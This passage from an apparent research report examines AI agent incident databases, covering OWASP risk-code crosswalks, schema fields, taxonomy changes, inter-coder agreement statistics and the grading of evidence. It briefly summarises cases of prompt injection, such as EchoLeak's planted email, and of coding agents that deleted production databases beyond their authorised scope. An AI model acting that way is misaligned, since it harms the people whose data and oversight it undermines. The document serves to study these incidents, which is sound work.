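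| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent acted harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope |

The crosswalk starts with any codes a curator has already given the record and keeps them in order. Rules then add every other code that the record's structured fields support, using the title and notes only for evidence those fields do not capture. A curator can override the result but must give a reason. The first code on the final list becomes the primary one. AIR also stores why each code applies and where it came from, so a critic can dispute a single rule without redoing the whole mapping.

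Suppose a coding agent installs a tampered plugin that runs a command on the developer's laptop. If a curator has already chosen ASI04 and a rule adds ASI05 (unexpected code execution), the record has both codes and ASI04 is primary. An engineer who searches for ASI05 will find the record, but a chart of primary codes would count it only under ASI04.

The 451 records within the scope of OWASP's list have 964 codes in total. Of these records, 101 have a single code and the other 350 have about 2.5 each on average. Only five have an override.

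The translation loses information and can't be reversed. Direct and indirect prompt injection can both be translated to ASI01, so the code alone does not show whether the attacker typed the instructions or hid them in an email. The codes also do not show whether anyone was harmed, so EchoLeak would fit ASI01 equally well if it had exposed the contents of a thousand inboxes.

Restricting the data to software agents also lowers the share of records that involve realized harm. The 36 records outside OWASP's scope are mostly failures of physical systems without generative AI, such as robots and vehicles. AIR has 44 records of such systems, and 43 of them involve realized harm. The share is 38% across the whole catalog and 32% among records about generative systems.

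People can also use the same code in different senses. OWASP (2025) gives the attack on Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, as an example of ASI02, tool misuse, while Cycode describes the attack as a compromise of the assistant. If an attacker tampered with the assistant itself, AIR's rule for ASI04 would also apply. For ASI10, a summary by Auth0, which sells login and identity software, refers to "compromised agents". The Replit agent would not qualify under that wording, because nobody had compromised it, but it probably would under AIR's rule, which requires only that the agent acted harmfully outside its authorised scope. Two companies could therefore publish totals for ASI10 that measure different things, so a crosswalk needs to cite the exact definition and edition it used.

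The totals for the ten codes are not a sound basis for ranking problems and deciding which to fix first, partly because one event can add to several totals. EchoLeak clearly fits ASI01, and a coder could also argue for ASI06, since the email was retrievable material that affected what Copilot did next. Some problems are also easier to document than others. A researcher can publish a planted email, but a forged message between two agents may exist only in a company's private logs, so a low total for ASI07 may mean only that outsiders rarely see such messages. If a rule assigns ASI04 whenever the attack pathway is a malicious component, the ASI04 total will partly repeat the total for that pathway.

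### Attempts at a common set of fields

Crosswalks would be easier to write if databases shared more fields from the start. Perset and colleagues began the OECD's framework with 88 candidate criteria from four sources: AIID, the OECD's monitor, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, and an OECD portal on product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 they considered important.

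Seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory:

- title
- description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The other 22 are optional, including the date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisations that developed or deployed it. People would normally use these facts to recognise the same event in two databases. Two people could each submit a complete report of the Replit deletion without naming Replit in a dedicated field. A link to the same article under supporting material might reveal the match, but they could easily cite different ones.

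The mandatory criteria also do little to distinguish agent failures. If records of the Replit and PocketOS deletions used only those seven criteria, they would probably have the same values for severity and type of harm, and the differences would be in the free text. The criteria for maximum autonomy and the interaction of several AI systems are optional, and no criterion covers an agent's tools, its permissions or the safeguards around it. The selection method may partly explain this, since a concern that is new with agents is unlikely to appear in three of four older schemes. Perset and colleagues expect others to adapt the framework, for example by making more criteria mandatory.

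*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes 30 fields, four of which hold submission details that would not be public. Agarwal and Nene compared the other 26 with the fields in AIID and AIAAIC, the independent collection of incidents and controversies, as both stood in September 2024. Only five fields existed in both databases: the identifier, title, date, developer and deployer. Six were in neither, including the application's version and the incident's severity and causes.

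Agarwal and Nene focused mainly on telecommunications and energy networks, and their schema has no field for autonomy, tools or permissions. Their comparison also somewhat understates what AIID contains. They mark it as having no link to news coverage, although AIID attaches whole reports to its records. Their list of AIID's fields also lacks the one it now has for the systems involved.

The table compares the two proposals with the four databases. The AIAAIC column relies on Agarwal and Nene, and the column for the OECD's monitor relies on the summary by Perset and colleagues, so either database may have added fields since those sources were written.

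| Fact | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor | AIR | OECD framework | Agarwal and Nene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and companies | System, developer, deployer | System, developer, deployer | Not listed | Vendor and target | Optional | System, developer, deployer |
| Version | No field | No field | Not listed | Not listed | Optional, with the name | Yes |
| Harm | Harmed party; type in optional taxonomies | Type, for paying members | Type and severity | Consequences; realized or not | Type and severity, mandatory | Eight types, plus severity |
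| Autonomy | Optional taxonomy | No field | Not listed | Level shown in the event | Optional; maximum level | No field |
| Tools and permissions | Free text only | No field | Not listed | Yes, though tool access is always unknown | No field | No field |
| What set the event off | Optional taxonomies | No separate field | Not listed | Attack pathway | Optional; wrongful or unintended use | General causes |
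| Safeguard and how it performed | No field | No field | Not listed | Yes, though mostly unknown | No field | No field |

Only AIR has fields for tools, permissions and safeguards, and only AIR records the agent's autonomy whenever possible. The main field it lacks is the system version, which both proposals include.

A new database of agent incidents should probably adopt the OECD's criteria and add an extension for agents instead of creating a competing schema. The extension could contain AIR's fields for autonomy, attack pathway, safeguards and realized harm. The database should also require the date and the product's name, and have optional fields for identifiers from other databases. Its records could then be added to an OECD-style collection without losing details specific to agents, and researchers could match them to records in AIR or AIID without guessing from the titles.

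### When the categories change

Records from a single database can also stop being comparable if its categories change. CSET's taxonomy has had two versions. The older one classifies autonomy as high, medium or low. The newer one uses numbers, with 1 as the most autonomous, so anyone who assumes that 3 means "high" will reverse the scale.

Converting high to 1, medium to 2 and low to 3 would avoid that mistake, but the definitions changed as well. The older "medium" requires a human to oversee the resulting action, while the newer level 2 requires someone who actively watches and can override the system in real time. If an agent issues refunds all night and a manager checks the list in the morning, an annotator could reasonably choose "medium" under the older version but should choose level 1 under the newer one. The older page lists 36 incidents as medium, and someone would have to reread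 all of them to convert them properly.

The newer version also has its own definition of AI harm: an entity must have experienced a harm event or issue that someone can link directly to the behaviour of an AI system. The published charts give one total for all classified incidents and another for those that meet this definition. For the information and communication sector, the totals are 82 and 59. The older version's total for this sector is 26, but annotators had classified only about 100 incidents under that version, so neither newer figure is evidence of a rise.

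Even the version's name can be misleading. The page for the older taxonomy calls it the "second edition", in nearly the same sentence used on the page for the newer one. If each label includes a version number, readers can identify the taxonomy without relying on its description.

Switching to a different taxonomy does not solve the problem. The AI Incident Database (AIID) also has labels from MIT's taxonomy, and its *MIT* page lists 416 of 988 incidents (42%) as intentional. Under the older version of CSET's taxonomy, 4 of 100 incidents were deliberate or expected. CSET's label records whether the system behaved roughly as someone responsible for it expected, whereas MIT's records whether the risk was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The incidents also differ, and software assigned MIT's labels while people assigned CSET's. To separate these explanations for the gap, a researcher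 would have to apply both taxonomies to the same incidents and compare the results case by case.

AIID's rules for old records create a less obvious break between old and new records. The guide that took effect in October 2026 expanded the vocabulary for agents and coding assistants. New incidents should have one tag for the specific system and another for its class whenever the evidence supports them. But Atherton and McGregor do not require editors who are correcting an old record for another reason to research a missing system tag. Editors should add the tag if the evidence is already clear, if the correction concerns the system, or as part of a planned audit.

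This is a reasonable use of volunteers' time, but it affects yearly counts of the tag "AI agent systems", which could rise partly because editors tagged recent incidents more thoroughly. A researcher could check for this by searching the descriptions of older incidents for mentions of agents and tagging a sample by hand.

### Frozen copies and live data

Kumar and colleagues based their figures on a copy of AIR that they froze on 5 September 2026, and they ask anyone reproducing their results to use that copy. The live registry has continued to change, with weekly reviews for new records, unavailable sources and corrections.

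Comparing two totals does not show what changed between them. Suppose the live registry had 502 records in December, 15 more than in the earlier count. Editors might have added 15 records, or added 25 and made ten merges. They might also have changed the outcome of some old records from "demonstrated" to "realized", which would not affect the total. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only if each release lists the records that editors added, merged or reclassified.

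Copies of the same database can differ greatly in size. AIID had 759 incidents in September 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene, and 1,366 in March 2026, according to a figure cited by Krawczyk and colleagues. Testing a crosswalk on the earlier copy would have covered little more than half of the incidents in the later one, and probably few of those involving agents.

Atherton and McGregor advise editors to look for patterns in a downloaded copy but to check the live site before changing anything, since another editor may already have merged or corrected the record. Researchers who publish should instead analyse a fixed copy, keep it, and give its date and the version of every taxonomy they used. If they combine two databases, they should copy both on the same day where possible. Otherwise an event that became public between the two dates could appear in only one copy, and they might conclude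 that the other database had missed it.

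## Do two coders give the same incident the same labels?

Two coders can read the same sources, apply the same definitions and still label an incident differently. If this happens often, a finding such as "92 records involve no attacker" depends partly on who did the coding. The usual check is to have two coders label the same records separately and measure how often they agree. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading, because two coders who both use one label most of the time will often agree by chance.

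### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 records describes an attack:

| | Coder B: attack | Coder B: not an attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: attack | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A: not an attack | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 records. But each coder used "attack" for only 10% of the records. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have chosen "attack" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "not an attack" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance alone would therefore produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

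kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The low figure here reflects a real problem, because the coders agreed on only five of the 15 records in which at least one of them saw an attack. Someone who marked all 100 records "not an attack" without reading them would also agree with Coder A on 90, but kappa would be 0.

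Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the coders had both marked 45 records as attacks and 45 as not, and disagreed on the other ten, five each way, agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. The table of counts is therefore worth publishing too. Kappa can't be calculated if both coders give every record the same value. If two coders entered "unknown" for tool access in all 487 records of the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), they would agree perfectly, but the formula would divide zero by zero.

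A widely used scale by Landis and Koch calls a result of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter convention for a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. That convention requires more than 0.80 for firm conclusions and allows only tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80.

Ordinary kappa suits ordered scales poorly because it penalizes a disagreement between severity levels 1 and 2 as much as one between 1 and 4. In quadratic weighted kappa, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two levels, so disagreements on a four-level scale have penalties of 1, 4 or 9. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

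Suppose two coders rate ten incidents, and each gives level 1 to four of them, level 2 to three, level 3 to two and level 4 to one. The average penalty expected by chance is 2.0. The coders agree on eight incidents and disagree on two, and each coder gives the higher level once. If both disagreements are between levels 1 and 2, the average penalty is 0.2 and the weighted kappa is 0.9. If both are between levels 1 and 4, the average penalty is 1.8 and the weighted kappa is 0.1. Ordinary kappa is 0.71 in both cases.

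Weighting makes sense only for categories that have an order, which attack pathways don't. "Unknown" also has no position on a severity scale, so disagreements about whether the sources establish the severity need to be counted separately.

### The MIT pilot

The makers of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to label records from the AI Incident Database (AIID), wanted to know whether models could do this as consistently as experts. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared them. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents under five taxonomies:

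- severity of harm, with a separate rating for each of ten types of harm
- risk level under the EU's AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable
- cause, with three ratings per incident
- risk domain, with seven categories
- risk subdomain, with 24 categories

The sample had one incident from each domain, plus a second from each of the three most common domains. The reviewers followed the same instructions as the models and used only the reports in AIID. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating.

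Before that discussion, the reviewers' weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for EU risk level, which Landis and Koch would call "fair" and "moderate". The tracker's makers think the likely reasons for the disagreement include incomplete incident reports, differences in the reviewers' experience, and taxonomies that require judgement about causes and regulation.

They then compared eight models with the consensus labels. Several models matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on severity, cause and domain without any change to the prompt. The models that fell short on subdomain did so by about one incident. The results for EU risk level were much worse. Four models (Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) scored below zero, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance.

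To fix this, the team had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, particularly where they disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. They tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies. It was also the most self-consistent model, giving the same answer 94% of the time on average over three runs on each incident. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 69%.

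Ten incidents are too few to establish much. Relabeling one changes a simple percentage by ten points, and the team treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. The 100 severity ratings came from the same ten incidents, so one misread report could affect ten of them. The negative scores are also fragile, since two extreme disagreements in ten can reduce a weighted kappa from 1 to 0.1, as in the example above.

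The team wrote the prompt's clarifications to address errors on ten incidents, then tested the revised prompt on the same ten, so the improvement might not carry over to others. Choosing the best of several models and prompts further inflates the result, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. The team plans a larger study and will hold back some human-reviewed incidents to check the tracker as they update it.

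The comparison also favours the models because the human baseline is the reviewers' agreement with each other, whereas each model's score is its agreement with their consensus. Suppose the two reviewers disagreed on four of ten incidents, and the consensus adopted each reviewer's labels for two of those four. The reviewers would have agreed with each other on six incidents, but each would match the consensus on eight. A model that matched it on seven would beat the human baseline while doing worse than both reviewers. Scoring a third reviewer against the consensus would be a fairer test.

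### Consistent labels can be wrong

Even a large study could show that a model matched the reviewers without showing that its labels were correct. A kappa of 0.31, whether between two experts or between a model and an expert, suggests that at least one of them is often wrong or that the definitions allow more than one answer.

Coders can also agree because a rule tells them what to assume. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), two researchers assumed the worst case whenever a report did not establish whether harm had occurred. One report described a chatbot that persuaded a user to have their dog put down. The researchers coded it as though the decision had been wrong and the user had suffered significant harm. Such a rule probably improves agreement, but the labels then partly reflect the assumption. AIR's rule for realized harm would not allow that assumption.

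Self-consistency is even weaker evidence, because a model that rated every incident "minimal risk" would be perfectly consistent. In the MIT pilot, Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average self-consistency but was among the three models that most clearly exceeded the human baseline on severity.

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, give an example of systematic error. They had three language models vote on the category of 6,639 incidents, then used human labels to estimate *precision*, the share of incidents with a given label that belong there. Precision was 93% for prompt injection but only 13% for weaknesses in vector stores (databases that let a system retrieve text by similarity of meaning), a category the models often confused with data poisoning. Running the same models again would probably reproduce much of the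 error.

Lambros and Wilson measured precision only on security advisories, so it may differ for incidents described in news articles. They also classified 46 agent incidents that another OWASP project had curated, and reproduced 26% of the label assignments. Agreement may be low partly because OWASP wrote the categories for language-model applications in general.

Different models often disagree too. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled failures in six kinds of agent task. Their kappa for the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, and was lowest on the two tasks with more complicated lists of failure types. These figures leave out failures that only one model identified. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that models given identical inputs and definitions could attribute the same failure differently.

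Models seem to be less accurate with more detailed categories. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models that labelled whole debates between agents sometimes identified the broad category of error but did especially badly on the finer categories. This is a reason to test a model separately on AIR's eight pathway families and on the detailed pathways within them.

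Many validation results are hard to judge because they are percentages that aren't corrected for chance agreement. If an action is absent from nine in ten incidents, a model that always labels it absent will be 90% accurate. *CooperBench* (2026), for example, reports that a model's labels for failures between coding agents matched human labels in 48 of 50 cases. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) also reports uncorrected percentages. It used GPT-4 Turbo to code how organisations had responded to 1,060 incidents. On a sample of 200, the model's accuracy was 87% for the type of action and 79% for who was responsible, which the paper calls "substantial agreement".

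### Press reports and agent traces

Coders who work from news articles often have to guess at facts such as the exact commands in the Replit case. A full trace, the log of an agent's steps, would settle these facts, so coders would probably agree more often if they had one.

Jiao and colleagues studied public reports of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Two coders labelled the incidents independently, and the team measured agreement on a random 150 before the coders resolved their differences. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for a flag marking cases where the worst outcome was plausible but unconfirmed. One of the hardest distinctions was between improper and malicious use, which depends on intent that a news report may not establish.

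By comparison, Cemri and colleagues (2025) reported a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, a list of 14 ways in which systems of cooperating agents fail. They studied traces from seven such systems on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. The annotators had helped refine the categories through repeated rounds of measuring agreement, so newcomers would probably agree less.

More recent studies of agent traces have had mixed results. *Sentry* (2026) reports kappas of 0.82 to 0.89 for three yes-or-no labels. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labelled 536 failures. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two coders, was 0.81 for the type of step where the failure occurred, but their kappa was only 0.37 for whether an agent had repeated itself or stopped making progress. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached only 0.40 on grounding, which covers lapses such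 as stating a count without confirming it.

Agreement seems to depend as much on the kind of question as on the amount of evidence. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.85 after five rounds on 50 traces. Agreement was better on failures that left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicted the agent's report, than on those that required a judgement about the agent's thinking. A trace would show whether a person approved a deletion, but coders could still disagree about whether the deletion was "significant".

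In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) used evidence more detailed than a news article but less detailed than a full trace. They coded 1,196 failures from issues and proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where developers share software, and 397 from research papers. Some of the GitHub failures had logs or descriptions of the fix. In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because boundary cases were ambiguous and coders interpreted detailed labels inconsistently. The researchers revised the definitions and wrote rules for borderline cases. A second annotator then coded 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 of those from papers without seeing any earlier labels.

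| Source | Evidence | What the coders labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Reports in AIID | Severity; EU risk level | 0.31; 0.56 (weighted) |
| Jiao and colleagues | Public incident reports | Harm; failure type; worst-case flag | 0.73; 0.67; 0.58 |
| Li and colleagues | GitHub records | Who or what was responsible; stage; capability; failure type | 0.71; 0.69; 0.67; 0.65 |
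| Li and colleagues | Research papers | The same four fields | 0.79; 0.61; 0.63; 0.72 |
| Cemri and colleagues | Agent traces | Failure type | 0.88 |
| *Repair or Resample?* | Agent traces | Type of failed step; stalled progress | 0.81; 0.37 |

The table can't show how much the type of evidence affects agreement, because the studies also differ in their coders, categories and measures of agreement. A cleaner test would have one group of coders label incidents from press reports and another group label the same incidents from traces.

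A list can also produce high agreement and still miss failures that occur. Li and colleagues checked 50 of their GitHub failures against MAST and judged that 39 fit none of its categories. They were promoting their own taxonomy, but a list built for cooperating agents would plausibly miss, for example, a failed connection to an outside service. A database that adopted MAST because of its high kappa could end up with many incidents under "other".

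### What the second coder sees

Agreement figures mean little unless the coders worked independently. According to the AI Incident Database, two annotators separately classify each incident under CSET's taxonomy. Other people then review the annotations, and a random selection goes through quality control before publication. The team can compare the two sets of labels to measure agreement and find the definitions that lead to disagreement.

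CSET's team also revised its definitions, examples and procedures over time. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report that the revisions reduced differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experiences to the work. Intangible harms are particularly difficult to label, since it may be impossible to know whether the harm happened or only could have happened.

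In AIR, by contrast, one curator labelled the records, and a second person then checked them all with those labels visible. Kumar and colleagues rightly reported no agreement figure, because this kind of review can't show how often two people would have chosen the same label independently. A reviewer who sees "semi-autonomous" beside the Replit deletion will probably ask whether that label is defensible, but she might have chosen "fully autonomous" if the field had been empty. The review is still useful for catching omissions and inconsistencies.

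Drafts from a language model create the same difficulty. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the traces of coding agents, and two people independently reviewed each trace and settled the labels. Their kappa was 0.78 to 0.94, but some of that agreement may come from starting with the same draft. The researchers had a good reason to use drafts, since they had more than 63,000 steps to annotate, but they could have estimated the effect by having two people label a small sample without drafts.

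A result from Li and colleagues might also reflect this influence. On the GitHub failures, the kappa between a language model's labels and the human ones was 0.81, compared with 0.65 between the two human annotators on their sample. The model may have applied the written definitions more consistently. But the team had used a language model to suggest candidate labels, so the human labels may not have been fully independent of it.

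Lambros and Wilson's reviewer labelled each incident from its text alone, then saw the three models' votes and made a final decision. A database that stores both sets of labels can use the first, blind set to measure agreement and publish the final set.

### A protocol for a small team

A database with two part-time coders could follow these steps:

1. Practise on 20 or 30 records, discuss every disagreement and write down boundary examples. Then freeze the definitions.
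2. Draw a random sample of about 150 other records and save a copy of the sources for each.
3. Have both coders label the sample from the saved sources, without seeing existing labels, a model's suggestions or each other's answers.
4. Calculate agreement separately for each field before any discussion.
5. Settle the disagreements, but keep both original labels and flag the record as disputed.

At three to five minutes a record, the sample would take each coder about 8 to 13 hours. A much smaller sample would give too imprecise an estimate of agreement. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators agreed on 71.4% of 21 cases before calibration, with a 95% interval of 50% to 86%. In the worked example of 100 records, a standard approximation gives a range of roughly 0.12 to 0.77 around the kappa of 0.44. With 150 records and the same pattern of answers, the range would still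 be wide, at about 0.18 to 0.71. If the coders can manage only 150 records, they should publish the range with the kappa.

A random sample will also contain few examples of rare categories. AIR has 25 records in which a generative AI system acted as an approval-gated copilot, and a sample of 150 would include about eight of them. The coders could label the other 17, but should report those results separately because adding these records to the sample would change the mix of labels and therefore kappa.

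For each field, the database should publish the number of records, the percentage agreement, kappa and the table of counts. Fields with many unknowns need separate figures for agreement on whether the sources gave an answer and agreement on what the answer was. Otherwise a field like AIR's safeguard outcome, which is usually unknown, could show high agreement mainly because both coders found nothing.

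Some fields allow several labels, such as AIR's codes for OWASP's agent risks. For these, the coders can calculate kappa for each label as a yes-or-no choice, or use the Jaccard index. The index divides the number of labels both coders chose by the number that either chose. If one coder chooses goal hijack and tool misuse and the other chooses goal hijack and memory poisoning, the index is 1/3. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) used this index when three people tagged five AI security incidents. Their scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, while ChatGPT's agreement with them was around 0.55. The index does not correct for chance, so it isn't comparable with kappa.

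An average across fields would hide the ones with low agreement. In *Repair or Resample?*, 86 of the 123 category labels that the researchers added when they settled the final annotations were for stalled progress, and they wrote an explicit rule for that category. Database maintainers could similarly clarify the definition of any field with agreement below 0.67, or merge the categories that coders confuse. They should then measure agreement again on new records, since the coders will remember the old ones.

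Boundary examples should cover the pairs of labels that coders confuse. Li and colleagues give good examples for assigning responsibility when an agent's call to an outside tool fails. If the agent invented a wrong argument, the failure is the agent's. If the request was valid but the service was down, the cause is external. If the service returned a malformed response and the agent did not check it, the label may be "mixed". These examples help because all three cases could look the same to the user.

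Some disagreements will remain after the coders have discussed them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently, because categories overlap and serve different purposes. The database should therefore attach the flag to the disputed field, with both labels and a sentence on why the coders differed. Researchers can then check whether a total changes when they use the other label. AIR already flags doubtful causal roles, but a single curator can flag only the doubts that occur to them. Double coding also reveals cases where both coders were confident but chose different labels.

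If a language model labels the rest of the database, the editors can test it against the settled labels from the sample. They should first set aside about 50 of the 150 records for writing the prompt and use the other 100 only for testing. They should report results for each category and repeat the test whenever they change the model or the prompt.

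## How should the evidence behind a record be graded?

Coders who rely on the same sources can agree on every label in a record and still be wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a headline reporting that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Two coders who had read only the news story would probably both have entered "agent acted".

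A typical record makes at least four claims:

- the event happened
- an agent caused it
- harm followed
- the stated mechanism is right

In the Swedish case, only the claims about the agent and its mistake fail. There is good evidence of how EchoLeak, the emailed attack on Microsoft's Copilot, worked, but none that it harmed a customer. The OpenClaw inbox deletion is much more certain than the explanation for it.

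One grade for the whole record can't show these differences. If editors grade a record by its best-supported claim, a false cause can get a high grade because the loss was real. If they grade it by its weakest claim, a well-documented deletion gets a low grade because nobody knows why the agent did it. If they average the grades, a middling result could mean that all four claims have middling support or that three are solid and one is a guess.

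Wang and colleagues used AI agents to check 253 incident records against the most detailed source available for each, such as a company's postmortem or a security advisory. The agents confirmed 168 records as written and another 76 (30%) after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two records conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. "Confirmed" means only that a record matched its source, which was often the company involved.

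### What existing databases do

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) admits a record only with a retrieved source and a word-for-word quotation. Kumar and colleagues preferred a vendor, researcher, advisory, court or regulator as the source. When they couldn't obtain the original, they accepted a secondary report and marked the record medium confidence. This produced 457 high-confidence and 30 medium-confidence records, plus the 52 leads in quarantine.

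Because 94% of the admitted records have the top grade, the grade does little to distinguish them. Filtering by grade can also remove a disproportionate share of the records with realized harm. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 314 are high-confidence, and 70 of those involve realized harm. By subtraction, the other 22 include 11 with realized harm. Keeping only the high-confidence records would therefore remove about 7% of the records but 14% of those with harm. This is probably because researchers publish their own demonstrations, while news of actual harm more often comes from journalists.

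The tiers mainly describe how close a source was to the event. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation shows only that a source made a claim. A quotation from the Swedish headline could have supported a medium-confidence record if nobody had found the broadcaster's investigation. AIR's public site still calls its contents "verified agent incidents". Enkrypt AI explains there that staff check each record against a retrieved source, so "source-checked" would be more accurate. A visitor could easily take "verified" to mean that staff had confirmed the event.

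The AI Incident Database (AIID) has no grades. Atherton and McGregor instead rank the sources an editor should look for when creating a record:

1. a primary public document, such as a court filing, regulator's notice, official investigation or company disclosure
2. an independent report with clear sourcing and a stable address
3. a specialist or local source with facts unavailable elsewhere
4. a first-hand social-media post, if it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it

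Editors then express doubt in the wording. They write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for an accusation in a pending lawsuit, but state a court's finding directly. If a company admits an event but denies wrongdoing, they state the event as fact and hedge the claim of wrongdoing. They still call the wrongdoing "alleged" after a settlement without an admission.

The main strength of these rules is that they treat claims separately. However, researchers can't sort a database by adverbs such as "reportedly", and it is often unclear how much of a sentence an adverb covers. In "Agent reportedly deleted emails after losing an instruction", the doubt could concern the deletion, the lost instruction or both. The source ranking also puts a company disclosure in the same class as a court filing. Atherton and McGregor warn that an institution can be authoritative about what it did and self-protective about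 who was responsible, but the ranking doesn't record this difference.

### Three grading systems from other fields

Military intelligence analysts commonly rate a report with a letter and a number. The letter describes the source's reliability, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F if there is no basis for judging. The number describes the information's credibility, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 if nobody can judge its truth. An improbable report from a usually reliable source might be rated B5.

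An incident database would benefit from grading the source separately from the information. If a stranger posts a credible account of an agent deleting files, an editor could enter F3, where F means the source's reliability can't be judged and 3 means "possibly true". But most people who report an agent incident do so only once and have no track record, so F would be very common. A single letter also works badly for companies, because their reliability depends on the subject. A company that admits its agent broke into another firm is probably more reliable on that point than on how well its safeguards work.

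Medical guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It rates the whole body of evidence on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. A panel can lower the grade for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or publication bias. It can raise the grade if, for example, the effect is very large or increases with the dose.

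Most agent incidents happened once, and the evidence consists of a few accounts. Under GRADE, the evidence for nearly all of them would probably be rated low or very low, so the ratings would separate records no better than AIR's tiers do. But the procedure is useful because the panel sets an initial rating based on the type of evidence and must give a reason for each change to it.

GRADE works better for general claims about mechanisms. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit incident offline as an app whose tests used the live site's database, and built a control version whose tests used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live records in about half of their sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This controlled experiment is good evidence that a shared database can lead coding agents to delete data. It is less direct evidence about Replit, since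 the models were different and the researchers had to invent parts of the setting. The harmful step in their version is running the tests, but it may have been something else in the original incident, where the Replit agent described running database commands after empty query results.

The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which collects reports of drug side effects, developed a scale for grading how likely it is that a drug caused an individual patient's reaction. The examples in the last column below adapt the scale to AI agents.

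| WHO-UMC category | Main conditions for a drug reaction | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits; no other explanation; reaction eases when the drug stops and, if a test is needed, returns when it restarts | Logs tie the agent's command to the loss, nobody else could have caused it, and a controlled rerun repeats it |
| Probable | Timing fits; other explanations unlikely; reaction eases when the drug stops | Only the agent was changing the data, but nobody has repeated the event |
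| Possible | Timing fits, but another explanation does too | An employee was changing the same data |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable; other explanations plausible | The agent's session ended before the deletion |
| Conditional | More data needed, or already under examination | The company is still investigating |
| Unassessable | Information insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it | Accounts conflict and the logs are gone |

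This scale suits the claim that an agent caused an event, because an editor using it has to consider other explanations. In the Swedish case, an editor would have had to ask whether a person could have deleted the files. "Conditional" and "unassessable" are worth keeping separate, since a new report might settle a conditional case.

Stopping the suspected cause is less informative for agents than for drugs. If a rash fades after a patient stops taking a pill, that is evidence that the pill caused it, but a deleted database stays deleted whether or not the agent keeps running. Restarting the cause has a better equivalent for agents. Wang and colleagues compare how often harm occurs with and without the condition identified in a report as the cause. The result shows that the condition can cause such harm, but not that it did so in the reported incident. The scale is also designed for reactions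 that are known to have happened, whereas an incident editor may have only a screenshot.

None of the three systems covers all four claims. The intelligence scale is most useful for judging whether the event happened and whether harm followed. The WHO-UMC scale is better for judging the agent's role and the mechanism, and GRADE offers a disciplined way to change a grade.

### Counting origins instead of articles

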